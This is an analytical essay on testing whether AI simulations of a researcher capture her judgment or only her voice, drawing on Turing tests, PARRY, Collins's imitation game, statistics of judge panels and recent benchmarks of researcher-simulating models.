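*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a way to check a stated reason without looking inside the model. The tester changes the factor that the model called decisive and sees whether the answer changes. For example, if the simulated Brandt writes that it trusts a result because it replicated, the tester presents the same study with a failed replication. If the simulation still accepts the result, it had some other reason for trusting it.

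### Does the reasoning matter if the conclusions match?

One can argue that a difference in reasoning does not matter in practice if it never changes an answer. Hoffman himself thought that a model of judgment need not resemble anything inside the judge. It would also be odd to hold a simulation to a standard that people fail. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites psychological experiments in which experimenters secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

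Goldberg's result also suggests that the copy may be the better adviser. Sauer reads some memos late on a Friday, so a simulation that applied her usual standards to every memo might be right more often than she is, just as most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. Goldberg also repeated a warning from the psychometricians Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model fitted to people with a shared misconception will reproduce it. Someone who only wants accurate answers might do better still with a panel, since the averaged ratings of all 29 psychologists scored 0.35, above both the typical psychologist and the typical formula.

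But Goldberg's psychologists never had to decide what to look at, because every patient came with the same eleven scores. The new patients also resembled the old ones. Much of the work in research is finding out which fact matters, and the question that settled the student's result, whether somebody had translated every test from one English set, was not on any list. Goldberg left that part of the work to people. He wrote that where records of outcomes exist, the human's proper role is that of a scientist who discovers new cues and better ways to combine them. Paul Meehl, who had collected Goldberg's data, gave a well-known example in 1954. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

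How much the reasoning matters therefore depends on how often new cases resemble old ones. If a simulated Brandt checks whether papers report their sample sizes and exclusions, its record on thousands of similar cases is good evidence of how it will do on the next. For a decision like Sauer's, there may be no similar case. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it and explaining it, and each needs its own evidence. Matching Sauer's past verdicts shows that a simulation can predict her decisions on cases of that kind, while writing a persuasive paragraph in her voice shows only that it can produce rationales.

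The reason given for advice also affects what people do next. Suppose the simulation tells the student not to start the three-month project, which is what Sauer would have said, but gives the small number of test questions as the reason. The student then writes more questions in English, translates them into the eleven languages, finds the same even improvement and starts the project.

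## What does it show when judges cannot tell a simulation from the original?

A simulation passes an indistinguishability test when judges cannot tell its output from the original's. If Sauer's closest colleagues read ten of her answers and ten from a simulation and could not say which were hers, most people would conclude that the simulation thinks much as she does. The test is attractive because nobody has to define good judgment or list what is special about Sauer's. But judges can also fail to tell them apart because they look for the wrong things or because nobody asked a revealing question, and a short test can miss a difference that the judges do notice.

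### Turing's game

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He started from a parlour game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be one. Turing then replaced the man with a machine, which succeeds if judges are wrong as often as they were with the man. Later in the paper, the judge has to decide which of two hidden players is a machine, and people now call this version the Turing test. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes, a forecast that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* discusses.

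The parlour game is closer to the test a simulated researcher needs, because it compares the machine with a human imitator. A developer could have both Tomas Brandt and the simulation answer questions as Sauer, then compare how often judges mistake each for her. If Brandt fools them as often as the simulation does, the judges are probably rewarding general competence and a few borrowed phrases.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

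Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, used a test like Turing's to check a simulated person in the early 1970s. His program, PARRY, played a paranoid patient in a typed interview. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…*, describe how it worked. The program:

1. searched each message for words and phrases that it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral;
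2. raised a variable called anger after an insult and one called fear after a threat, with a third, mistrust, rising along with them, and lowered all three after a friendly or neutral message;
3. picked a ready-made sentence from a list that suited the topic and the levels of the three variables.

If PARRY recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with its topic or changed the subject.

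Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that a computer had produced one of each pair, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They then asked 100 computer scientists, who might be better at spotting a program, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both groups did about as well as chance.

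Paranoia was convenient to simulate because a paranoid patient may dodge a question or answer with suspicion, as a program does when it has not understood. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) includes one psychiatrist's comments during an interview. He asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and the program, PARRY, replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow from his question, but he took the program's fault for a symptom, suggesting that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly.

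Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, mocked the method in a 1974 letter to the *Communications of the ACM*. He announced a program that simulated infantile autism and needed only an electric typewriter. The user typed a question and the typewriter did not respond. He said experts could not tell this from the behaviour of a real patient. The joke is unkind to autistic children, but he had a fair point that almost anything will pass for the original if the original does very little that judges can check.

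Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, had already tested RANDOM-PARRY, a version of PARRY that replied with the program's sentences chosen at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with a patient's, 34 correctly identified which was which. RANDOM-PARRY had passed as well as PARRY did. Colby's chapter concludes that if a poor model passes a test, the test is probably weak.

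Colby and Hilf did better by asking psychiatrists to rate the answers on particular features, such as anger, delusions and bizarreness. PARRY seemed more suspicious than the patients (4.33 against 2.87) but less deluded (1.51 against 3.06). On bizarreness, the patients scored about 2.3, PARRY 3.5 and RANDOM-PARRY 4.9. Psychiatrists who could not say which transcript came from a machine could still describe how the two differed, and the developers could use their ratings to decide what to fix. However, the gap between PARRY and RANDOM-PARRY on how badly the "patient" understood language could have been due to chance.

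An average can also hide a mismatch. In an earlier test, psychiatrists rated PARRY and the patients as almost equally paranoid on average. But Colby had used two versions of PARRY, and their errors largely cancelled out. Psychiatrists found the strong version, which had delusions about the Mafia, more paranoid than the patients, and the weak version less paranoid.

A newer study has a similar problem, although it uses no judges. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had a language model impersonate each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and respond to 30 statements about scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it really is. On average, the simulations' views differed from the humans' by only a few percent, but the simulations were less inclined to realism and held more coherent sets of opinions. Somebody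 simulating Sauer needs to match one person, inconsistencies included, and a close average match over more than 500 people is little evidence of that.

### A sociologist among the physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist who learned to pass as a physicist, tested himself the way developers now test simulations. He has studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including sociologists. He could discuss the physics over dinner, but he could not do a calculation, help build a detector or contribute to a paper. He calls this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. The physicists had contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work and add to it.

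In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2017) recounts his two attempts to pass as a gravitational wave physicist. In the first, which *Nature* reported in 2006, one physicist set seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two took Collins for the physicist. The rules excluded mathematical questions, according to *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Robert Evans.

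Imitation games can be hard to pass. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, report that judges could pick out people who had not spent long enough among the group they were imitating. In related experiments, blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while few sighted people spend much time with blind people.

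About ten years after his first attempt, Collins suspected that his expertise had faded and took a harder test. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions, and nine people answered them. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics") without knowing who wrote it, so totals could range from 8 to 32. The table gives the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
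|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 other physicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

Specialists in the field scored Collins almost as high as their own colleagues and well above physicists outside it. Less expert markers found smaller differences between the same answers. The gap between the gravitational-wave physicists and the social scientists who answered was ten points when specialists marked, seven when the markers knew Collins's work, and zero when they were ordinary social scientists.

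One question did expose Collins. It asked why a planned detector, the Einstein Telescope, would be underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind, for which a shallow tunnel would be enough. That had been a good answer ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground matter more and that escaping them requires much greater depth. When Collins marked the physicists' answers, he thought they were wrong until he asked around. His knowledge of the field was out of date, as was the fine-tuned model's picture of Dennett's views on robots.

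### Did Collins understand the physics?

If Collins passed by imitation, his success is a warning about fluent simulations, but many people think he passed because he understood the physics. Collins insists that the 2006 game was not a hoax and that he showed genuine understanding. A comment piece by Daniel Davies in *The Guardian*, excerpted in the forum post *Faking It*, asked whether his understanding was simulated or real. The physicist Chad Orzel was not surprised by the result. In *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (2006), he points out that some of the best science writers have no science degree, and that explaining physics in words is a different skill from calculating a signal.

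Orzel also thought that style had influenced the judges. The real physicist used more technical jargon, and by his account the judges felt that this person was trying too hard to impress. But Orzel misremembered the vote as seven to two in Collins's favour. Seven judges could not tell which was the physicist and two chose Collins, so his explanation can apply to at most those two.

*Physics World*'s reviewer objected to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had argued that many physicists hardly use mathematics when they talk or referee, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that it was central to his work. The reviewer would also rather have a physicist from another field as a referee than a sociologist with interactional expertise. The marks of the department's other physicists (19 of 32) do not show which would referee better, because answering questions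 about a speciality is different from finding a mistake in a paper.

Both sides can be right about what they saw. Collins probably did understand the questions, and nobody asked him to do anything that only a contributor could. His own account also describes something outsiders miss, which the questions did not cover. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber, who had claimed to detect gravitational waves decades earlier, published a paper claiming new evidence. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, because the community no longer thought Weber credible. The paper looks like respectable physics to an outsider, and to the automatic screening software of a large preprint server.

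Collins calls the ability to know which colleagues to believe "domain-specific discrimination", and he felt he had lost this ability more than any other. He saved 104 emails from the first two days after the first detection in 2015, and he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people who wrote them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. Deciding which evidence to trust is part of research judgment, but none of the eight questions was about whose claims to believe, so Collins could score 25 out of 32 even after losing much of that ability.

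Current language models are not quite in Collins's position, because they can do some of a field's work as well as talk about it. The parallel holds better for one person's decisions, because a simulation can talk fluently about how Sauer decides and still be unable to decide as she would about the student's result.

### Distinguishing advantage

The gaps between rows in Collins's table suggest a way to state exactly what a pass means. Suppose a judge reads one text at a time and says whether the original wrote it. The judge's distinguishing advantage is how much more often the judge says "original" of the original's texts than of the simulation's. For a set of judges *J*, it is the largest such gap that any of them achieves:

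Adv(*J*) = max over judges in *J* of | P(judge says "original" | original) − P(judge says "original" | simulation) |

An advantage of 0 means that no judge in the set can tell the simulation from the original, and 1 means that at least one judge always can.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) provides figures for this calculation. Each participant talked with one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. Participants called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time and real humans human 67 percent of the time, so the gap was 0.13. They called ELIZA, a program that Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist with a few simple rules, human 22 percent of the time, so its gap was 0.45. These are averages over all participants, so the best individual judges were probably better at telling programs from humans.

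Under this definition, whether a simulation passes depends on the judges. Suppose a simulation uses Sauer's phrases exactly as often as she does, but objects to suspiciously even results 50 percent of the time, while she objects 90 percent of the time. A reader who goes by her phrases says "original" of 80 percent of her memos and 80 percent of the simulation's, so this reader's advantage is 0. A colleague who says "original" only if the memo objects would say it of 90 percent of hers and 50 percent of the simulation's, an advantage of 0.4. A panel of a hundred readers like the first has an advantage of 0, and adding the colleague raises it to 0.4. Adding judges can raise a panel's advantage but never lower it, so passing with one panel doesn't show that the simulation would pass with a better one. If everyone on the panel goes by style, a pass shows only that the simulation matches her style.

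Many judges rely on style. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) asked participants to explain their decisions. The most common reasons concerned linguistic style (35 percent) and social and emotional traits (27 percent).

### Too human

Some tests show the judge a human and a machine together and ask which is the human. Here the advantage follows from the judge's accuracy *A*, the share of correct answers:

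Adv = | 2*A* − 1 |

A judge who is right half the time has an advantage of 0. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.2, and so does one who is right 40 percent of the time, because being reliably wrong also requires noticing some difference.

GPT-4.5's success in live conversations depended on a persona prompt, which told it what kind of person to play. In Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, each participant talked with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes. The figures for GPT-4.5 without the prompt come from UC San Diego's account of the same research.

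| System | Participants chose the machine as the human | Participants were right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% | 0.12 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% | 0.28 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% | 0.58 |

Turing forecast that judges would be right at most 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 met that standard even without a persona. But participants could tell GPT-4.5 with a persona from a human quite well. They picked the wrong one as the human so often that reversing every answer would have made them right 73 percent of the time. On this measure, the persona made GPT-4.5 easier to distinguish from people (0.46 against 0.28). Only LLaMa-3.1 with a persona was close to indistinguishable, since participants judged it human 56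 percent of the time, which could easily be chance.

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with or without the persona, so the 37-percentage-point difference in its score came from a change of manner. Benjamin Bergen told the university that the models won partly by making mistakes as people do, and he now thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. A voice-matching test of a simulated Sauer would have the same weakness, and judges might find a simulation that exaggerated her habits more convincing than Sauer herself.

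### Questions that reveal the difference

Students at UC San Diego were slightly better judges than the people the researchers recruited online. The researchers suggest this may be because the students could ask about things they shared with the human, such as details of the campus. Whatever the reason, a judge can only notice a difference that the questions bring out.

The useful questions for testing a simulated researcher are diagnostic ones, which the original would answer differently from other competent people in the field. For Sauer, one such question is whether to spend three months on eleven suspiciously even results. Asking whether to report sample sizes would not help, because every competent researcher would say yes. A simulation that gives the field's average answer will pass on any question that is not diagnostic.

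Suppose one question in ten is diagnostic and a tester picks ten at random. The chance that none of the ten is diagnostic is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

About a third of such tests therefore contain no question that could distinguish Sauer from a well-informed stranger writing in her voice. The tester would need 29 questions for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The judge also has to know what Sauer would say. Collins's markers in the second-to-last column were judging answers to the Einstein Telescope question, and could see almost no difference between anyone's answers.

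### Too few trials

Judges can notice a difference and still fail to prove it. Suppose a judge sees 20 pairs of answers, each with one by Sauer and one by the simulation, and tries to pick Sauer's. By the usual standard, the result counts as evidence of a difference only if a guesser would do as well less than 5 percent of the time. The judge therefore needs at least 15 right answers, which a guesser would get about 2 percent of the time. Fourteen is not enough, because a guesser would get 14 or more about 6 percent of the time.

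Suppose the judge can tell the difference and is right 60 percent of the time in the long run. The chance of getting at least 15 right is only about 13 percent. In the other 87 percent of tests, the tester would wrongly report that the judge could not distinguish the simulation from the original. Statisticians call the 13 percent the test's power. Raising it to 80 percent takes more than 150 pairs.

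Rare diagnostic questions make this worse. If one question in ten is diagnostic, and the judge always gets those right and guesses on the rest, the judge's accuracy is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The tester would then need more than 600 pairs. If every question were diagnostic, five would be enough, because someone guessing would get all five right only about 3 percent of the time. Better test designs therefore start with choosing good questions, which can save hundreds of trials.

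Adding more judges does not automatically solve the problem either. Advantage is defined by the best judge's score, and the best of many guessers can score well by luck. If 20 people each guess on 20 pairs, there is about a one in three chance that at least one gets 15 or more right. The tester has to retest the top scorer on a new set of answers before believing the score.

Statisticians use an equivalence test to argue that two things are the same. The tester decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. A common way is to calculate a 90 percent confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data, and see whether all of it lies inside the limits. Suppose the tester treats any accuracy between 40 and 60 percent as equivalent to guessing. A judge who gets 10 out of 20 pairs right has an interval from about 32 to 68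 percent, so even a score of exactly half fails the test. If judges are guessing, the tester needs a little over 200 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of showing it.

Choosing the limits means deciding how much error to accept. If one question in five is diagnostic, a judge who recognises every diagnostic answer and guesses on the rest is right 60 percent of the time. A tester who sets limits of 40 to 60 percent is therefore prepared to accept a simulation that gets about a fifth of the questions visibly wrong.

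Equivalence testing cannot make up for judges' failure to notice important differences, as PARRY's results show. Of 41 psychiatrists, 21 were right, which gives an interval of 38 to 64 percent, too wide to pass. Adding the computer scientists gives 53 right out of 108 and an interval of 41 to 57 percent, so PARRY passes. But the interval for RANDOM-PARRY, a program that ignored every question, is 39 to 59 percent, and a few more judges' replies like the ones Colby received would have let it pass too. A larger sample measures more exactly what these judges could tell from these transcripts, and they could not tell RANDOM-PARRY from a patient.

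### Block's machine

Even an endless test with perfect judges might not show whether a machine is intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could respond sensibly to anything people said to it without being intelligent at all. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that a person could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions make sense. They might choose replies that his imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. It does the same after each of the judge's replies, matching the whole conversation so far.

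Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking and the machine only looks up their results. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. In a similar case from clinical judgment, Hoffman's two formulas gave the same answers by different calculations.

One objection is that Block is using "intelligent" in a new sense. He answers with a man called Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the two are playing each other. Most people would stop calling Jones a genius when they learned this, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" already depends on the method. Block also says that Martians with minds very different from ours could be intelligent, as long as they do not work like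 his machine.

The machine could never be built. Basic English, a simplified version of the language, has 850 words, which can form about 10²⁹³ different hundred-word strings, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only a tiny fraction of the strings made sense, there would be too many to store. Block accepts that the machine is possible only in principle, which is enough for his purpose because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

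For people who want Sauer's advice, Block's objection matters less than it first seems. If a table contained what she would say in every possible conversation, its users would get her advice, whatever they thought of its inner life. But nobody can test every conversation. A tester sees twenty answers, or two hundred, and has to guess how the simulation will respond to the rest. Knowing how it produces its answers helps with that guess. If it only looks up Sauer's old opinions, it will have nothing to offer on a result that nobody had foreseen.

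### Dennett's defence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose answers specialists later picked out from five choices 51 percent of the time, defended Turing's test in "Can Machines Think?" (1985). He argued that an unrestricted conversation is a very demanding test because a judge can ask about anything and follow up on the answers. To keep up, a machine needs a great deal of knowledge about the world and the ability to apply it to new sentences. No machine could store all the replies in advance, so one that passed a thorough interrogation would almost certainly have to work them out.

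According to the summary in Firschein (1986), *Turing Tests*, Dennett thought the original test "plenty strong if well used" but complained that weakened versions were everywhere. PARRY's test was one of these. The interviewers did not know that they might be talking to a program, so they had no reason to ask awkward questions, and the judges could not ask any. Colby and Hilf admitted in 1972 that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

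Dennett compared Turing's test to a quick check for a great city, such as whether a visitor can see a Rembrandt and hear a symphony orchestra there on the same day. A city that offers both almost certainly offers much else. The check stops working once a small town learns what the visitor will look for and buys a Rembrandt. Similarly, if judges expect Sauer to say "my guess is", developers can make a simulation use the phrase without reproducing Sauer's reasoning.

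In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), Dennett was more relaxed about the contests the test had inspired, and thought they had led to useful discoveries about what machines can do. But he had written in 1985 that Turing never meant the test to evaluate particular models of how a mind works. Turing wanted to end arguments about whether machines could think, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whose thinking a machine resembles. A model could convince the most thorough interrogator that it was intelligent and well informed, and still tell the student to start the project.

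## Do language models learn a researcher's judgment along with the voice?

The direct evidence suggests that language models seldom learn a researcher's judgment from published papers, but the tests are few and have real weaknesses. In the most ambitious test, published in March 2026, Gu and colleagues asked models to solve problems from a topic the researcher had only recently taken up, so that repeating old methods and phrases would not be enough.

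### A change of topic

The benchmark covers 217 AI researchers and 3,422 of their first-author papers, about sixteen each. Gu and colleagues took the passages on background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. They grouped each researcher's papers by topic and held back the most recent topic for the test. They then gave a model a description of the problem in a held-back paper, had it write its own approach and solution, and compared these with the researcher's.

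One researcher, for example, had written a paper about what follows from sentences containing "and" and "or". The held-back paper was about whether a strong language model can teach a weaker one by explaining its answers. The earlier paper has no method for that. A model could learn something useful from it only by noticing how the researcher tends to narrow a question or what evidence they accept.

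The main results come from the 100 researchers whose papers ten PhD students had annotated by hand. Each model was tested under five conditions: with no earlier work, with two papers by somebody else, with two of the researcher's papers on earlier topics, with two of the researcher's other papers on the new topic, and with the real motivation and core idea of the held-back paper. The last condition gives a rough upper limit on performance.

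GPT-5-nano, a small model, then scored every text from 1 to 5 on five features:

- foundational premise, or whether the text frames the problem as the researcher usually does;
- strategic preference, such as favouring general theory over practical applications;
- logic mapping, or whether the argument proceeds as the researcher's arguments do;
- keyword style, the researcher's characteristic terms;
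- taboo avoidance, or staying away from methods the researcher has criticised.

These are the scores for GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the main comparison:

| What GPT-5.1 saw | Premise | Strategy | Logic | Keywords | Taboos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier work | 4.16 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 3.81 | 4.40 |
| Another researcher's papers | 4.08 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.77 | 4.32 |
| Own papers, earlier topics | 4.26 | 4.45 | 4.14 | 3.84 | 4.42 |
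| Own papers, same topic | 4.51 | 4.63 | 4.34 | 3.99 | 4.52 |
| The real core idea | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.48 | 4.08 | 4.61 |

The researcher's papers on earlier topics raised the premise score by 0.10, about a fifth of the distance to the upper limit. Papers on the same topic raised it by almost three quarters of that distance, but they may contain the methods the model had to come up with. For the other three models in the main comparison (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5), papers on earlier topics changed the premise score by 0.03 or less.

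Gu and colleagues conclude that models can imitate an individual's behaviour, because the models scored higher with the researcher's own papers than with a stranger's. But a stranger's papers lowered scores compared with no papers, so part of that gap comes from distraction. On a separate score for overall similarity to the real proposal, all four models did slightly worse with the researcher's earlier papers than with no papers.

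Three PhD students also sorted 100 texts per condition into four groups:

| Model and papers it saw | Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | Copied earlier research | Tried to think like the researcher and failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, same topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen-3-235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
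| Qwen-3-235B, same topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |

When the topic changed, the most common failure was reusing a technique from the old papers. For example, if one of Sauer's papers described hiring native speakers to write test questions, a simulated Sauer might recommend hiring them for a problem that has nothing to do with language.

### How far to trust these scores

GPT-5.1 scored 4.16 on premise without knowing whose work it was imitating, although the scorer's instructions assign a 3 to text that "could have been written by any researcher in the field". Llama 3.1 scored only 3.77 even when it had seen the real core idea. Scores therefore depend much more on the strength of the model than on knowledge of the person. The field-average baseline, the score for answering as a typical competent researcher would, is already close to the top of the scale.

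The standard prompt may also have encouraged copying. It described the model as a brilliant researcher and called for a solution that used the past papers as inspiration, rather than a prediction of what this particular researcher would do.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that introductions are an indirect record of thinking, because discussion, revision and field conventions all shape them. Researchers often write the introduction last, when they know the answer, and present the work as if the question had led straight to the method. The test also supplied the problem, so it did not cover the choice of what to work on.

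The human ratings also have limits. The three students agreed only moderately (0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement), and none was the researcher being simulated. The published ratings cover only texts written by models, so nobody knows how many of the researchers' real proposals the students would have put in the "succeeded" group. The figure of 0 to 2 percent is best read as meaning that these students rarely thought the models had succeeded.

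Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5.1. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 model configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, as simulated researchers advising an AI agent on 200 scientific tasks. Each model played four characters from profiles of about 200 attributes, such as an agronomist who wants detailed guidance and prefers familiar methods. With GPT-6 Astra, the agents behaved differently towards different characters, but their average task score was 46.2 out of 100 with a profile and 44.9 without. The experiment shows that newer models can play several kinds of researcher, but it had no real researchers to compare them with. Wu and colleagues say that their method does not establish that a simulation represents any particular researcher.

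### Fine-tuning on the papers

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models. In one version, they trained a separate copy for each researcher. In the other, they trained one model on everybody's papers, with a written profile of the researcher before each example. Word overlap in the table is a ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a text shares with the researcher's own.

| Model | Word overlap | Premise | Strategy | Logic | Keywords | Taboos |
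|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no fine-tuning | 22.1 | 3.03 | 3.15 | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.1, one copy per researcher | 22.5 | 3.05 | 3.31 | 3.00 | 3.15 | 3.28 |
| Llama 3.1, joint | 28.0 | 2.81 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 2.86 | 3.50 |
| Qwen 3, no fine-tuning | 23.1 | 3.51 | 3.66 | 3.44 | 3.36 | 3.62 |
| Qwen 3, one copy per researcher | 23.4 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.49 | 3.37 | 3.69 |
| Qwen 3, joint | 27.2 | 2.71 | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.82 | 3.34 |

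Joint training raised word overlap by four to six points and lowered every other score except Llama's for taboos. The joint models probably learned how introductions to AI papers usually sound, which increases the overlap with any of them, and lost some of what distinguishes one researcher from another. The lower keyword scores suggest that this loss affected voice as well as judgment. Gu and colleagues likewise suggest that training on many people at once averages out their individual patterns.

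The separate copies hardly changed, but that may only be because they had too little to learn from. Each hand-annotated researcher had about 19 papers, whose introductions total fewer than 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and some of those introductions were held back for the test. By contrast, the fine-tuned models that readers preferred to trained writers had learned from novelists' complete works.

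Qwen 3 improved most when Gu and colleagues had it revise its draft in several steps, the last of which used a written description of the researcher's habits. Its premise score rose from 3.51 to 4.01 and its taboo score from 3.62 to 4.21, while word overlap fell. The description had the same five headings as the scoring sheet, so the model had some advance information about what would be scored. The gains still suggest that a model can follow a habit described to it more easily than it can infer one from a pair of papers.

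### Predicting the next paper

The Sci-Twin benchmark, introduced in *MirrorMind*, seems to show more success. It covers 200 scientists from many fields, with 30 to 60 publications each. Half of its questions are about whether a scientist has worked on a certain concept, with yes-or-no answers. The other half, called "style-based," involve picking the summary of the scientist's next paper from ten options. On these, the MirrorMind system, running on GPT-4o-mini, chose correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

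Most of that success requires no model of the person. GPT-4o-mini was right 42 percent of the time without a memory system. Qwen3-14B was right 49 percent of the time with MirrorMind and 37 percent without a memory system. A scientist who has just published three papers on heat in cities will probably publish a fourth, and a program can find it by matching the subject.

The "style-based" questions therefore measure mostly topic, and *MirrorMind* reports the results as "Style-Based Topic Metrics". The questions do concern a scientist's choice of problem, but mainly the predictable part, which is staying with a subject. A harder version would use only cases where a scientist changed direction.

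MirrorMind also builds a map of each scientist's concepts and preferred methods, meant to capture how the scientist reasons. The map may have helped a little. With each underlying model, the best general-purpose memory system scored within about five points of MirrorMind, while the others were six to eleven points behind it.

### The loss from a wrong word and a wrong decision

Models are likely to learn style before judgment because of how training scores their predictions. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss, in which a comma has the same weight as a word that reveals a decision.

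Stropkay and colleagues trained a small model on each of eight novelists and used this loss to measure style. They defined the distance between two authors as the extra loss per token when each one's model is tested on the other's book. For seven of the eight novelists, the model clearly distinguished its own author from the others after one or two rounds of training, each of about 650,000 tokens. The difference is not only a matter of subject. L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson both wrote Oz books, and Thompson's model had a lower loss than Baum's on the disputed fifteenth book, which scholars now credit to her.

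Suppose Sauer writes a memo of 600 tokens, about the length of an average introduction in the benchmark by Gu and colleagues. Suppose also that knowing her style saves a model 0.3 bits per token, which means that it gives each token she actually wrote a probability about 23 percent higher than before. Over the whole memo, it saves

600 × 0.3 = 180 bits

The memo also contains one decision. If an outsider would consider eight courses of action equally likely, a model that knows which one she will choose saves

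log₂ 8 = 3 bits

A model that learned all of her style and nothing about her decisions would therefore get 180 of the 183 available bits, or 98 percent. A developer who watched only the loss would think training had nearly finished.

Even 3 bits is generous, because nobody's decisions are that predictable. Suppose Sauer objects to suspiciously even results 90 percent of the time, and a typical researcher does so 50 percent of the time. A model that knows this about her saves, on average,

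0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

each time the question comes up. That is worth less than two tokens of style. Three hundred such occasions would save about 160 bits, which is less than her style saves in a single memo.

The numbers are invented, but the imbalance does not depend on their exact values. Style affects every token, while a decision matters only at the few tokens that first reveal it. Once the memo has said "don't start the project", any competent model can infer her decision from the text, so a model that predicted it in advance has no further advantage.

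A model can still learn a pattern that reduces its training loss only slightly. Models learn many facts that take up only a few tokens in their training text, and with enough examples of Sauer's decisions, a model could learn her habits too. But her published work contains few examples, and they are a biased selection.

### What papers leave out

A published paper records the option the researcher chose and usually leaves out the others. A model that reads Sauer's paper can learn that she checked the translations, but not which seven other checks she considered or why she dropped them. It also cannot tell an option she rejected from one that never occurred to her.

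Some of a researcher's habits may leave no trace in her papers. Suppose she abandons every project whose results look too even, and her colleagues know her for this. Her papers will contain no such results and may never mention her objection to them, so a model trained on those papers may have no examples of it to learn from.

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, use the term "Storytelling Tax" for what is lost when publication turns a search with many branches into a straight story. The published paper leaves out the failed experiments and rejected hypotheses. It also leaves out the record of which ideas the researcher accepted, revised and rejected, which Liu and colleagues regard as evidence of what the researcher thinks good research is.

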